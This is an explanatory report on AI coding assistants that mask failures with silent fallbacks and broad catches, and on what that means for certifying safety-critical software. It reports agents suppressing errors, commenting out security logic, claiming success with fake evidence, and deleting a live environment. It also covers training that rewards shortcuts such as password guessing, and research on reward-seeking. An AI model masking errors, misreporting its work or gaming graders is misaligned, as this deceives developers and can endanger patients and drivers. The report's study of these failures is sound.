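In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that AI tools may not need qualification if someone verifies their outputs "fully and independently". It said an organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA did not mention coding assistants, but the principle would cover them, and the requirement for independence would count against relying on tests written by the same assistant as the code. EASA's latest concept paper on AI, which was open for comments until August, concentrates on AI applications in aviation, including advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

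The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not seem to have published a position on AI-written flight software. Its AI safety roadmap includes the principle of using as much existing regulation as possible, according to an FAA presentation (2024). In *BWB and AI* (2026), the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an aircraft that AI had helped to design. The consultancy expects the FAA to hold such a design to the existing safety requirements. The FAA would probably treat AI-written flight code similarly.

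For cars, the tool rules in ISO 26262 already apply to an AI coding assistant. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Validas says this standard also depends on tool confidence for the tools used to build that AI.

The FDA has published guidance that mentions AI tools, but it doesn't cover how to verify AI-written code in a device. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) applies to software that manufacturers use in production or quality management, including AI tools. It makes no recommendations on verifying the software in the device itself and refers manufacturers to older, general guidance for that. A pump maker could apply it to an AI tool that inspects finished pumps, but not to pump code written by an AI assistant. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI, but that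 paper concerns devices that contain generative AI.

The revision of IEC 62304 won't settle the matter for medical devices soon either. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the July working draft's annex on health software that contains AI adds no mandatory requirements. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, wrote in July that the committee had received nearly 1,500 comments on its previous draft and was preparing another. The institute expects a final draft no earlier than 2028 and the new edition perhaps not until 2029.

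## How often AI assistants write failure-masking code

How much extra evidence a certifier should demand depends partly on how often AI assistants mask failures, but nobody seems to have published a good figure for this. A useful figure would compare the share of error handlers that hide the error in an assistant's code with the share in programmers' code for similar work. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* counted 41,374 cases of one pattern in AI-written changes, but we can't tell from a total whether people would have written fewer.

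Researchers and users have seen AI assistants mask failures often enough to show that the tendency is real. They have better measurements of what looks like the opposite fault, leaving out checks that a program needs.

### What users report

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 apparent safety failures, and three human reviewers confirmed 547 of them. A "safety failure" here means unintended harm during ordinary use, such as deleted files, so the incidents need not involve physical equipment such as pumps or brakes.

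Thirteen of the 547 (2.4%) were what the paper calls *evasive repair*, in which an agent gets rid of a warning, an error or a failing test by masking the failure instead of fixing the bug. One was the case, described earlier, of the agent that commented out security logic and later wrote that it had been "leaving TODO comments everywhere". None of the 185 research papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed had described this kind of failure.

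Thirteen may be too low even for this collection. The paper attributes 122 incidents partly to "reward exploitation", where an agent pursues a sign of success, such as a passing test, over working software. Some of those shortcuts probably hid errors too. Another 53 incidents involved fabrication, which includes made-up data fields, and a made-up field may amount to a plausible default.

A bigger problem is that users can only report what they notice. In one incident, an agent set up a database that cost $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data, without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived. An invented sensor reading produces no bill, so users are less likely to notice it.

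Issue trackers can understate how often agents mask errors, because users may be less likely to notice a masked error than other failures. Suppose agents delete important files 1,000 times and mask errors 1,000 times, and users report half of the deletions but only 1% of the masked errors (these numbers are invented). The tracker then contains 500 deletions and 10 masked errors, so deletion looks fifty times as common as masking.

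Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers overrepresent severe, visible failures. They prioritised precision over completeness when filtering, so poorly documented incidents were more likely to be excluded. Because they collected only failures, not successful tasks, they can't estimate how often an agent fails at a given task. The incidents are concentrated in a few popular tools, especially Claude Code. The 2.4% is therefore a share of confirmed complaints and doesn't show that masking is rare.

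### What researchers saw when they looked

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit) in tests that ran up to November 2025. The group recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. One of its three main findings was that agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of reporting them to the user. The agents tended to write just enough error handling for the application to run from start to finish.

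Two examples from a journal application show how a masked failure can look to a user. The application's "Generate AI Summary" button was supposed to send a diary entry to an AI service and display a short summary. In one example, the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request failed and the application displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". In the other, the code caught the error and wrote it to the browser's developer console, while the screen stayed on "Generating…". With the stuck screen, the user can at least see that something is wrong. The stock sentence is plausible, so a user who had a good day might never question it.

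DAPLab gives no count for each pattern, so its results can't show whether agents suppressed one error in three or one in fifty. The study had no comparison group of programmers building the same applications. Two of the five tools ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the five were not fully independent.

In IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, Jamie Twiss reported a more controlled test. He gave several models, ten times each, a short program that crashed because it used a column missing from its data. No change to the code could fix this, because the data wasn't there. GPT-5 made the program run every time by using the row number in place of the missing value, while the older GPT-4 did not.

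Filling the missing column with row numbers is worse than crashing. If the column had held patients' weights in kilograms, the code would have given the patient in row 70 a plausible weight of 70 kg, and a dose-calculation program would have accepted it.

Ten out of ten is too consistent to be luck, but the result comes from only one task. Twiss also told the models to return only code, which removed the easiest way to report the missing column. GPT-5 could still have written code that raised a clear error, so the instruction doesn't fully account for the result. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the test is weak evidence about what developers use now.

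*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a similar test on a larger scale. Its researchers took programs with known bugs, fixed them correctly, and then asked agents to fix the same bugs. The agents should have changed nothing, but on a large fraction of the tasks they edited the correct code. The paper calls this *action bias*, a tendency to act when an agent should abstain. Editing correct code doesn't necessarily mask an error, but in both tests the agent should have said that there was nothing for it to fix. This suggests that the behavior Twiss found isn't limited to the case of one missing column.

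### Evidence of too little error handling

Other researchers have found AI-written code that fails to handle errors at all. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, gave four models 230 Java tasks from real projects and compared each result with the version a person had written. They counted *conditions*, the smallest true-or-false tests in a program, such as `x > 5`. Each generated function then received a score:

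```
score = (shared conditions + extra conditions) / human's conditions - 1
```

"Shared" conditions appear in both versions, and "extra" ones appear only in the model's. If the human version has two conditions and the model's has one, the score is 1/2 − 1, or −0.5. The paper calls any function with a negative score less robust than the human's.

On average, 43.1% of the generated functions that compiled scored lower than the human versions on this measure of robustness, 42.9% scored the same and 14.1% scored higher. The human versions contained about two conditions each, and the models' averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.8.

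The score only compares the total number of conditions in the model's version with the total in the human version, because shared and extra conditions add up to all the conditions in the model's version. A function that replaced a necessary check with a pointless one would score zero, the same as the human version. The count also includes loop conditions, so a simpler loop could lower a model's score.

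The researchers read 400 of the low-scoring functions and found that about 90% of the problems were missing checks. The most common was a missing null check, which confirms that a value exists before the program uses it. In 70% of cases the problem was in the first line, where a careful programmer would normally check the inputs. The models often came close to writing the check, since `if` was among their top three predictions for what to write next in 69% of the places where it was missing.

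This is good evidence about missing checks in code from those four models, which were small even when they came out in 2024. Of the functions written by the larger Qwen model, 33.9% were less robust, compared with 45.8% for the smaller one. The gap may have narrowed a lot since 2024.

The study provides almost no evidence about broad catches because only about 3% of the functions, whether written by people or by models, contained a `try`-`catch` block. For the larger Qwen model, that is about five functions.

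CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found a similar pattern in code from working projects. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, analysed 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) and classed 320 as co-written with AI and 150 as written by people alone. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. The company says AI-generated code often leaves out null checks, early returns and thorough exception logic.

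CodeRabbit had to infer who wrote each pull request, so it looked for signs of AI use and assumed people had written the rest. Its human group may therefore contain some AI-written code, in which case the real difference could be larger than the reported one. It also counted problems per pull request rather than per line, which would exaggerate the difference if the AI-assisted changes were longer. The company has an interest in the result because its report recommends its own product.

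Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a CodeRabbit-sponsored article about the same research, reverses this finding. It says AI-generated pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions, which readers could easily take as proof that assistants handle errors too eagerly. The report is more reliable here, because CodeRabbit was counting problems, and a correct error check isn't a problem. The article also describes the sample as 470 repositories, while the report describes it as 470 pull requests.

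Security researchers have found a similar pattern. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 confirmed security flaws in agent-written code that had passed its tests. The largest of its three categories is omission, where the agent left out some protection, and the most common single type of flaw is also an omission. Only four flaws involved an unsafe default, which the agent left unchanged in the code it was given.

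### How people compare

People also write bad error handlers, and one large comparison found the problem more typical of human code than of AI code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) analysed more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The human functions came from over 17,000 GitHub projects, and three models wrote their own versions from the functions' descriptions. Static analysers checked all the code for many kinds of fault, including empty catch blocks. The paper lists improper exception handling among the weaknesses of the human code, and unused constructs and leftover debugging code among those of the models' code.

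This makes it harder to claim that masking is mainly an AI problem, but the comparison isn't quite even. The AI versions were simpler and on average almost seven lines shorter, so they may have had fewer bad error handlers only because they had fewer handlers. The models also saw only a description of each function, which might not mention a handler that a programmer added after the program failed in use.

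The follow-up study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), has the same limitation. It extended the work to C and to 787,562 pairs of functions. The AI versions had roughly half the lines and half the branching of the human ones. They may have fewer branches because they omit checks or because they do the same job more simply.

A third study has no human comparison but allows a rough estimate of how often handlers go wrong. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave 4,442 Java tasks to five models and checked the results with SonarQube, an analyser made by Sonar, their employer. They report how many bugs each model produced and what share involved exception handling. This category can include catching overly broad exceptions without reacting properly, and disregarding exceptions that Java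 requires a program to deal with. Multiplying the two figures gives these estimates:

| Model | Lines of code | Exception-handling bugs | Per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | about 71 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 288,126 | about 59 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | about 47 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 196,927 | about 57 | 29 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | about 36 | 30 |

That is about 270 bugs in 22,210 programs, or one for every 82 programs. The rate is low, but the analyser finds only what its rules describe. A handler that catches one specific error and returns an old reading, as in the infusion pump example, can satisfy such rules. Many of the tasks were also short programming exercises, which may rarely call for a fallback.

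Sabra and colleagues also found that the models often used generic exceptions, writing `throw new Exception()` where a program should raise something specific, such as `SensorTimeout`. The error is still raised, but masking becomes more likely in the calling code, which can't identify the sensor timeout by type and has to catch every exception to handle it.

The paper doesn't make clear how common this was. It lists generic exceptions among the top issues for three of the models, but its breakdown of *code smells* (signs of poor design) puts exception handling below 0.1% for every model. Most of the generic exceptions may be counted under another category.

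### Missing checks and broad catches in the same code

The two sets of findings seem to conflict, since some describe assistants that handle too few errors and others describe assistants that handle too many. One short function can do both. This invented example calculates a dose from a patient's weight:

```python
def dose_mg(patient_id):
    try:
        record = database.load(patient_id)
        return record.mg_per_kg * record.weight_kg
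    except Exception:
        return STANDARD_DOSE
```

The function never checks the weight, and it catches every error. Suppose the drug's dose is 2 mg per kilogram, the standard dose is 150 mg, and the patient really weighs 70 kg.

| Weight in the record | Result without the handler | Result with the handler |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 140 mg, correct | 140 mg, correct |
| Missing | The program stops with an error | 150 mg |
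| 0 | 0 mg | 0 mg |
| 154 (entered in pounds) | 308 mg | 308 mg |

Multiplying by a wrong number doesn't raise an exception, so the broad catch does nothing about the last two rows, which need a check instead. The handler changes only the failure that would have been visible without it. For a 10 kg child, the same handler would have returned 150 mg instead of 20 mg.

The obvious repair is to add the missing check:

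```python
        if record.weight_kg is None or record.weight_kg < 1:
            raise InvalidWeight(patient_id)
```

If an assistant puts these lines inside the `try` block, they don't make the function safer. The check raises an error, the broad catch discards it, and the function returns 150 mg. A weight of zero used to produce an obviously wrong dose of 0 mg and now produces a believable one. Counting conditions as a measure of robustness would show an improvement. The team must also remove the broad catch, and they still need a way to detect a weight entered in pounds, since 154 kg is a possible weight.

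A study can therefore find too little error handling or too much in the same code, depending on what it counts. The setting probably matters too. The models that Li and colleagues tested wrote one function at a time and never ran it, so they had no error message to respond to. DAPLab's agents and those Goedecke described built whole applications over many rounds, which gave them more opportunities to suppress an error or add a fallback. CodeRabbit's results don't fully fit this explanation, because its AI-assisted changes came from real projects and still lacked checks. No study here measured both missing and excessive error handling in the same code.

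### Agent pull requests and newer models

Researchers could get a better count from existing data. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presents a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had written by August 2025, including the individual code changes for 33,596 of them. The paper lists common failure patterns among the questions the collection could help answer. Researchers could take a random sample of error handlers from these code changes, judge whether each one would hide a failure, and do the same for handlers that people wrote in the same projects.

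*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) measured how much of the changed code the projects' tests executed in 4,882 of the collection's pull requests. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested kind, with tests missing up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. Only about half of the pull requests that changed tested code also changed any tests. Moran didn't judge whether the handlers were good or bad, but a handler that no test runs may run for the first time during a real failure.

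*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents working from a command line claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of their failed runs. This figure doesn't measure how often agents write failure-masking code, since an agent could do either without the other. A developer who checks the work can discover a false claim of success the same day, but a masked error is part of the program and may mislead its users for years.

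*FeatureArc* (October 2026) comes closest to testing the latest models. Its agents, including one that uses Claude Opus 5.5, add features to a program in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. After a stage failed, the agents overlooked the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its actions for testing, whether or not the previous stage had failed.

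These were ordinary mistakes, and the study doesn't report how many involved error handling. The agents had a chance to find them because they kept working on the same program. If they overlooked mistakes that made a hidden test fail, they would probably also overlook an error handler that makes everything appear to work.

Improta and colleagues tested a somewhat older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of their tasks, and their analysers found defects in about two thirds of its answers. The researchers had chosen tasks that tended to produce problems, so the figure overstates how often the model produces defective code in normal use. The figure also combines many kinds of defect, with no separate rate for masked errors.

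## AI-written code in medical, automotive and infrastructure software

Most of the evidence that AI assistants mask failures comes from Python, Java and web applications, where a short handler can hide almost any error. Controllers in pumps and brakes mostly run software written in C or C++. C has no exceptions, and many C++ projects ban or restrict them. An assistant writing this software has few chances to add a broad exception handler, but it can still ignore a return code or invent a default value, like the zero in the earlier flap-angle function. Studies of AI-written embedded code have barely examined whether assistants do this as often in C as in Python.

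Safety also depends on software outside the controller. Hospital servers, cloud services and control-room programs for power grids often use Java, C# or Python, and a masked failure there can affect a device whose own code is correct. For example, a hospital server might calculate an infusion rate and send it to a pump. If a broad catch block on the server replaces a missing patient weight with a standard one, the pump receives a valid rate and delivers it accurately, so inspecting the pump's C code would not reveal the mistake.

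Engineers also use scripts to prepare data for controllers. A Python script might turn a sensor's test measurements into the calibration table that a C program reads. If the script writes a zero when a row causes an error, the C program can follow every coding rule and still look up a wrong value.

### Two tests of MISRA compliance

Umer gave five models the same short prompt, asking for C++ code that implemented popular checksum algorithms and complied fully with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a block of data, which the receiver recalculates to check whether the data changed in transit. Each model wrote between 52 and 69 lines, and Umer checked the code with a static analyser against the 2008 edition of the standard.

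None of the programs complied. DeepSeek-V3's program had the fewest violations, 13, but was the only one that failed to build. GPT-4o's had 18 violations, Microsoft Copilot's 25, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 32 and Meta AI's 67.

The violation counts are a rough guide at best. Twelve of GPT-4o's 18 violations came from one line of test data, and 44 of the 155 violations in all five programs were automatic conversions between signed and unsigned numbers.

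None of the 20 rules that the models broke concerns error handling. This is weak evidence that the models handle errors well, because almost nothing in a checksum function can fail. Error handling matters more in the code that responds when two checksums don't match, which Umer did not ask the models to write.

Öztop (2026) ran a similar test in C for a student report at Middle East Technical University, *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*. The December 2025 versions of six assistants wrote two functions three times each. One function calculated a CRC16 checksum, and the other performed COBS, an encoding that removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark its end.

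The assistants did well on CRC16, averaging between 0.3 and 2.3 violations of MISRA C:2012 per program. COBS was harder:

| Assistant | COBS programs that worked, out of 3 | Average violations per program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 3 (one after a correction) | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 9.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2 | 9.7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 15.3 |

Claude had the fewest violations but also the fewest working programs: two of its encoders added extra zeros. Öztop suggests that Claude may put following coding standards ahead of getting the algorithm right. Three attempts are too few to establish that, and Gemini did fairly well on both measures. Still, this result and DeepSeek's failed build in Umer's test are good reasons not to treat a low violation count as a sign that code works.

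ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, which raised their counts. In an aircraft project, that decoder would be extraneous code.

### A plausible default in a checksum

Öztop's COBS request addressed one kind of error by requiring explicit checks of the space left in the output buffer. But Öztop judged the programs on an ordinary 12-byte message, not on how they behaved when the buffer was full.

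The study still contains what looks like a plausible default. Öztop gives this line as an example of how the CRC16 functions began:

```c
if (data == NULL) return 0;
```

Checking for missing data is good practice, but the code returns 0 when data is missing, and 0 is also a valid checksum. In the version of CRC16 that Öztop requested, any message consisting only of zeros has a checksum of 0, so a caller that receives 0 can't tell whether the data was missing. If the stored checksum is also 0, perhaps because that part of memory is blank, the two numbers match and the program treats the missing data as intact.

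Öztop counted such lines as violations for a different reason, which is that MISRA C advises giving each function a single exit at its end. An assistant could fix that like this:

```c
uint16_t crc = 0U;

if (data != NULL)
{
    crc = calculate_crc(data, length);
}
return crc;
```

The warning disappears, and missing data still produces a checksum of zero. A safer function would return a status code and pass the checksum back separately.

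The COBS programs also broke the single-exit rule more than any other rule, 68 times. The models often broke it by returning early after an error check, such as one for a full buffer. A company that chose the assistant with the fewest violations could therefore get the one that wrote the fewest error checks.

### A cruise control tested in simulation

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025), from the Technical University of Munich, tested how AI-written code behaved as well as whether it followed rules. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote C++ code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead.

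Kirchner and Knoll's pipeline first checked the program's structure and whether it compiled. A static analyser then checked it against rules that included MISRA's, and unit tests checked its results. When a check failed, the model received information about the error and tried again. Kirchner and Knoll advise withholding the details of failed unit tests so that a model can't tailor its code to those tests.

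Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass all these checks. About half the attempts went on the unit tests and about a quarter on the static analyser. The three finished programs then each drove a simulated car behind another car whose behaviour varied at random. All three stayed roughly 10 metres behind it, and none exceeded the braking limit of 5 metres per second squared.

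This is a much better test of whether code works than a count of violations, but it didn't measure error handling. The requirements covered distance, speed and acceleration, and the paper describes no run in which the camera failed or a distance reading was missing.

Suppose one of the programs had reused the last distance whenever a reading failed (this example is invented). It would have passed the simulation, because no reading failed there. On a road, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h when the camera fails with the gap at exactly 10 metres. The program keeps receiving 10, so it holds its speed. If the car ahead now brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap in metres after *t* seconds is:

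```
gap = 10 - 0.5 * 5 * t^2
```

The cars collide after two seconds with a speed difference of 36 km/h. A simulated run with the camera switched off could have exposed the problem.

### How many embedded teams use AI

The widely reported figure that more than 80% of embedded software teams use AI comes from RunSafe Security, a company that sells protection for embedded software. For a 2025 report, RunSafe surveyed more than 200 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. According to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*, 80.5% used AI tools in embedded development, and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production.

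More respondents had deployed AI-generated code than were using AI tools, which is odd. Some may have stopped using the tools or received the code from a supplier, or respondents may have interpreted the questions loosely. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that only 19% cited code generation as a use, compared with 28% for testing and validation, perhaps because respondents were naming their main use.

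"Production" is also a broad term. The 83.5% includes limited deployments, and a team could count code for a settings menu as well as code for an alarm. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI-written code has reached products of this kind, but it doesn't show how much of that code performs a safety function.

AI is also popular for testing, and an assistant can make the same mistake in the tests as in the code. According to Help Net Security, 96% of respondents were confident that they could find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code with their existing tools. That confidence may not extend to an error handler that returns an old sensor reading, which can be dangerous even if it gives an attacker no vulnerability to exploit.

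### Medical software

RunSafe Security lists medical devices among the products that already run AI-generated code, but its percentages combine all the sectors it surveyed. StarFish Medical prohibits AI code that its programmers don't understand, and Innolitics gives advice on getting devices with AI-written code past the FDA. This suggests that medical companies are using AI coding assistants or want to, but neither company gives figures.

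Hospital software may be more exposed to failure-masking code than medical devices are. It is written in languages closer to those in which researchers have seen AI assistants suppress errors, and some of it, such as scheduling software, doesn't have to meet device standards. Yet a scheduling system that silently drops a follow-up appointment can delay someone's cancer treatment.

### Cars

The best figures on cars come from a very small poll. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from nine partners in a German research project, seven from industry, one from a university and one from a research institute. All nine used generative AI tools, and most used them to write code. The group is too small to represent the car industry, and its members already work with AI researchers, so the poll shows only that some automotive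 engineers use the tools.

Only one of the nine used AI to handle requirements. Petrovic and colleagues think this is because most of the tools are commercial services, and carmakers don't want confidential requirements to leave the company. If so, some assistants may be writing automotive code without the documents that specify what should happen when a sensor fails. An engineer could include the relevant requirement in the request, but would first have to realise that the assistant needed it.

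The review also lists six research projects that used language models to generate automotive code. Three produced Python for driving simulators, for functions such as emergency braking. Two produced C, including one for brake lights, an oil-level warning and a backup for power steering. Masking in simulator code can't directly hurt anyone on the road, but it could make a poor braking function look safe if the simulator program hid the cases where the function crashed.

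### Infrastructure

Evidence on infrastructure comes mainly from companies that run large computer systems, and much less from power or water utilities. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop "mission-critical" software, and 81% of them said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months.

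Undo's examples of mission-critical systems are trading platforms and networking infrastructure, so many of the incidents probably put nobody in danger. "Linked to" is also vague enough to include bad advice from a chatbot. Two of the survey's other results are more relevant to masking. The leaders reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. A wrong diagnosis would make a masked failure even harder to trace.

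An anonymous Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same loss of understanding, saying people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

### Amazon's outages

The best-known dispute about AI-assisted changes also involves Amazon. Its shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Roytburg's (2026) *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes another, on 2 March, in which the checkout showed wrong delivery times and the company reportedly lost 120,000 orders.

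A briefing note for an Amazon meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times, which saw the note and is quoted in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026). Roytburg adds that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025, and that the reference to AI was gone from the note by the time of the meeting.

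Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer makes a change on an assistant's advice, the change is AI-assisted even if a person typed every line. The note also covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered about a week. The reply includes no technical report, so outsiders can't check how much AI contributed.

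The companies' new controls are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, which Amazon called false. The Safety Mag describes extra approvals and documentation for critical code changes over a 90-day period. Amazon's denial and The Safety Mag's account could both be right if the approvals applied to all critical changes, whether or not engineers used AI.

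An earlier outage, in December 2025, affected Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Orosz recounts that four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed a user error, a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Quinn (2026), a critic of the company, objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon wants the productivity gains of AI tools without accepting their risks.

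The accounts describe a live system being deleted and bad advice being followed, but nothing in them points to a masked failure. The outdated wiki is still a warning for teams that plan to give an assistant their hazard analysis. If a pump maker cut the time its pump may run without a flow sensor from ten minutes to two but left the old document on an internal website, an assistant could write a ten-minute limit and cite that document as justification. A hurried reviewer might accept it.

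### What injury and recall records could show

None of these studies, surveys and news reports traces an injury or a recall to an AI-written error handler. They didn't search injury or recall records, so they don't rule out such cases.

Records of failures exist for all three sectors. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes reports in its MAUDE database. The FDA's recall database also gives causes, such as software design. Carmakers that recall a vehicle must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes these descriptions along with complaints from drivers. Utilities report major power disturbances to the Department of Energy, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation analyses significant failures on the grid.

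Searching these records for "AI" would probably miss most cases, because the standard reports focus on what failed and don't routinely identify who or what wrote the code. An investigator could look for typical signs of masking, such as a device that kept displaying an old reading or never sounded its alarm. The investigator would then need the manufacturer's records to connect a case to an AI assistant.

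| What the investigator has to establish | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|
| The software detected an error before the harm | The device's event log, or a laboratory test that reproduces the fault |
| A handler hid the error | The source code of the version in use |
| An AI assistant wrote the handler | The project's version history, or saved sessions with the assistant |

Masking can remove the evidence in the first row, because a handler that discards an error may leave nothing in the log. Version history is also an unreliable record of authorship. Some assistants add their name to the changes they make, but when an engineer pastes in a suggestion from a chat window, the history usually lists only the engineer.

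## Why assistants mask failures, and whether training or instructions stop it

Programmers who use AI assistants have offered several explanations for why the tools mask failures. Training may reward code for running, even when it doesn't do what it should. Assistants may also imitate error handlers that people wrote, or they may lack information about how the rest of a system handles an error. All of these could be true at once, and the evidence for each is indirect. The cause matters for prevention because instructions may do little to stop a behavior that training rewards.

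### Rewards for code that runs

AI companies train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a programming task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, often by running tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Goedecke thinks models learn to include fallbacks because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed in training. He calls this his "best guess" and did not test it. He also found forum users who blamed reinforcement learning for the same habit, but they were presumably guessing too.

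Jamie Twiss, who found that GPT-5 replaced a missing column with row numbers, suspects that the reward for masking failures comes from users. If people accept code that runs and reject code that crashes, a company that trains on their choices teaches its model to avoid crashes. This is also conjecture. If Twiss is right, the habit would be harder to correct than one learned from a company's own grader. The company can add checks to its grader, but users who accept a plausible default usually don't know it is there.

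### Illustration: tests that favour a silent fallback

Suppose a model writes programs that depend on an outside service, and the service fails in 10% of test runs. The tests check only whether the program returns an acceptable result.

Code that stops and reports an error when the service fails passes only the 90% of runs in which the service works. Code with a silent fallback passes those runs too, along with the 60% of failed runs in which its substitute answer satisfies the test, for a total of 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 96%.

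Six percentage points may not sound like much, but training compounds the difference. Suppose the company keeps only the attempts that passed in each round, and trains the model to reproduce that mixture in the next round. If 10% of the attempts had a silent fallback at the start and the rest reported the failure, the ratio of the two after *n* rounds is:

```
fallback / reporting = (10 / 90) * (96 / 90)^n
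```

Half the attempts have a silent fallback after about 34 rounds, and 90% have one after about 68. Real training is more complicated, but it also reinforces whatever scores higher.

These tests don't reward silence as such. A program that used the same fallback and also reported it would pass 96% of runs as well, so the model has a reason to write the fallback and no reason to report it. The company can change this by requiring a report whenever the service fails:

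| What the code does when the service fails | Pass rate if tests ignore reporting | Pass rate if tests require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure and stops | 90% | 100% |
| Falls back silently | 96% | 90% |
| Falls back and reports it | 96% | 100% |

The tests wouldn't have to check for a report after every failure. If they require one in a share *q* of the failures and ignore reporting in the rest, code that stops passes 90 + 10*q* per cent of runs and code that silently falls back passes 90 + 6(1 − *q*) per cent. Stopping therefore scores higher once the tests require a report in more than 37.5 per cent of failures. Falling back with a report scores higher than falling back silently if the tests require a report in any of the failures.

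### Evidence that training can reward the wrong thing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a training mistake of this general kind. In a few tasks that required the model to operate a computer through its screen, it started at a login page without a password and scored better if it guessed one. Anthropic found that models also guessed passwords in tasks where training did not have this flaw. It then checked all its computer-use training tasks, found that about half either rewarded shortcuts or made them possible, and removed those tasks for the time being.

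Goedecke's guess assumes the same two steps, that a flawed test rewarded a habit and that the habit then spread to other work. The password case shows that both steps can happen at a leading AI company, but it doesn't show that they happened with fallbacks.

### Writing to a grader's taste

A model may also learn to consider what the grader rewards and write code to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

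The study used three choices of coding style: single or double quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and "defensive" or "offensive" error handling. Defensive code catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback, while offensive code fails fast. The researchers picked all three as choices with no correct answer. For error handling, that is reasonable in short exercises but would not be in software for an infusion pump.

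The method works like this:

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional news articles, memos and papers. In them, the grader gives higher marks to one style, while another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model they are testing on these documents. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears.

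The opposing authority is necessary because a model that had read only about the grader might assume users wanted the same thing and follow the grader's preference to please them.

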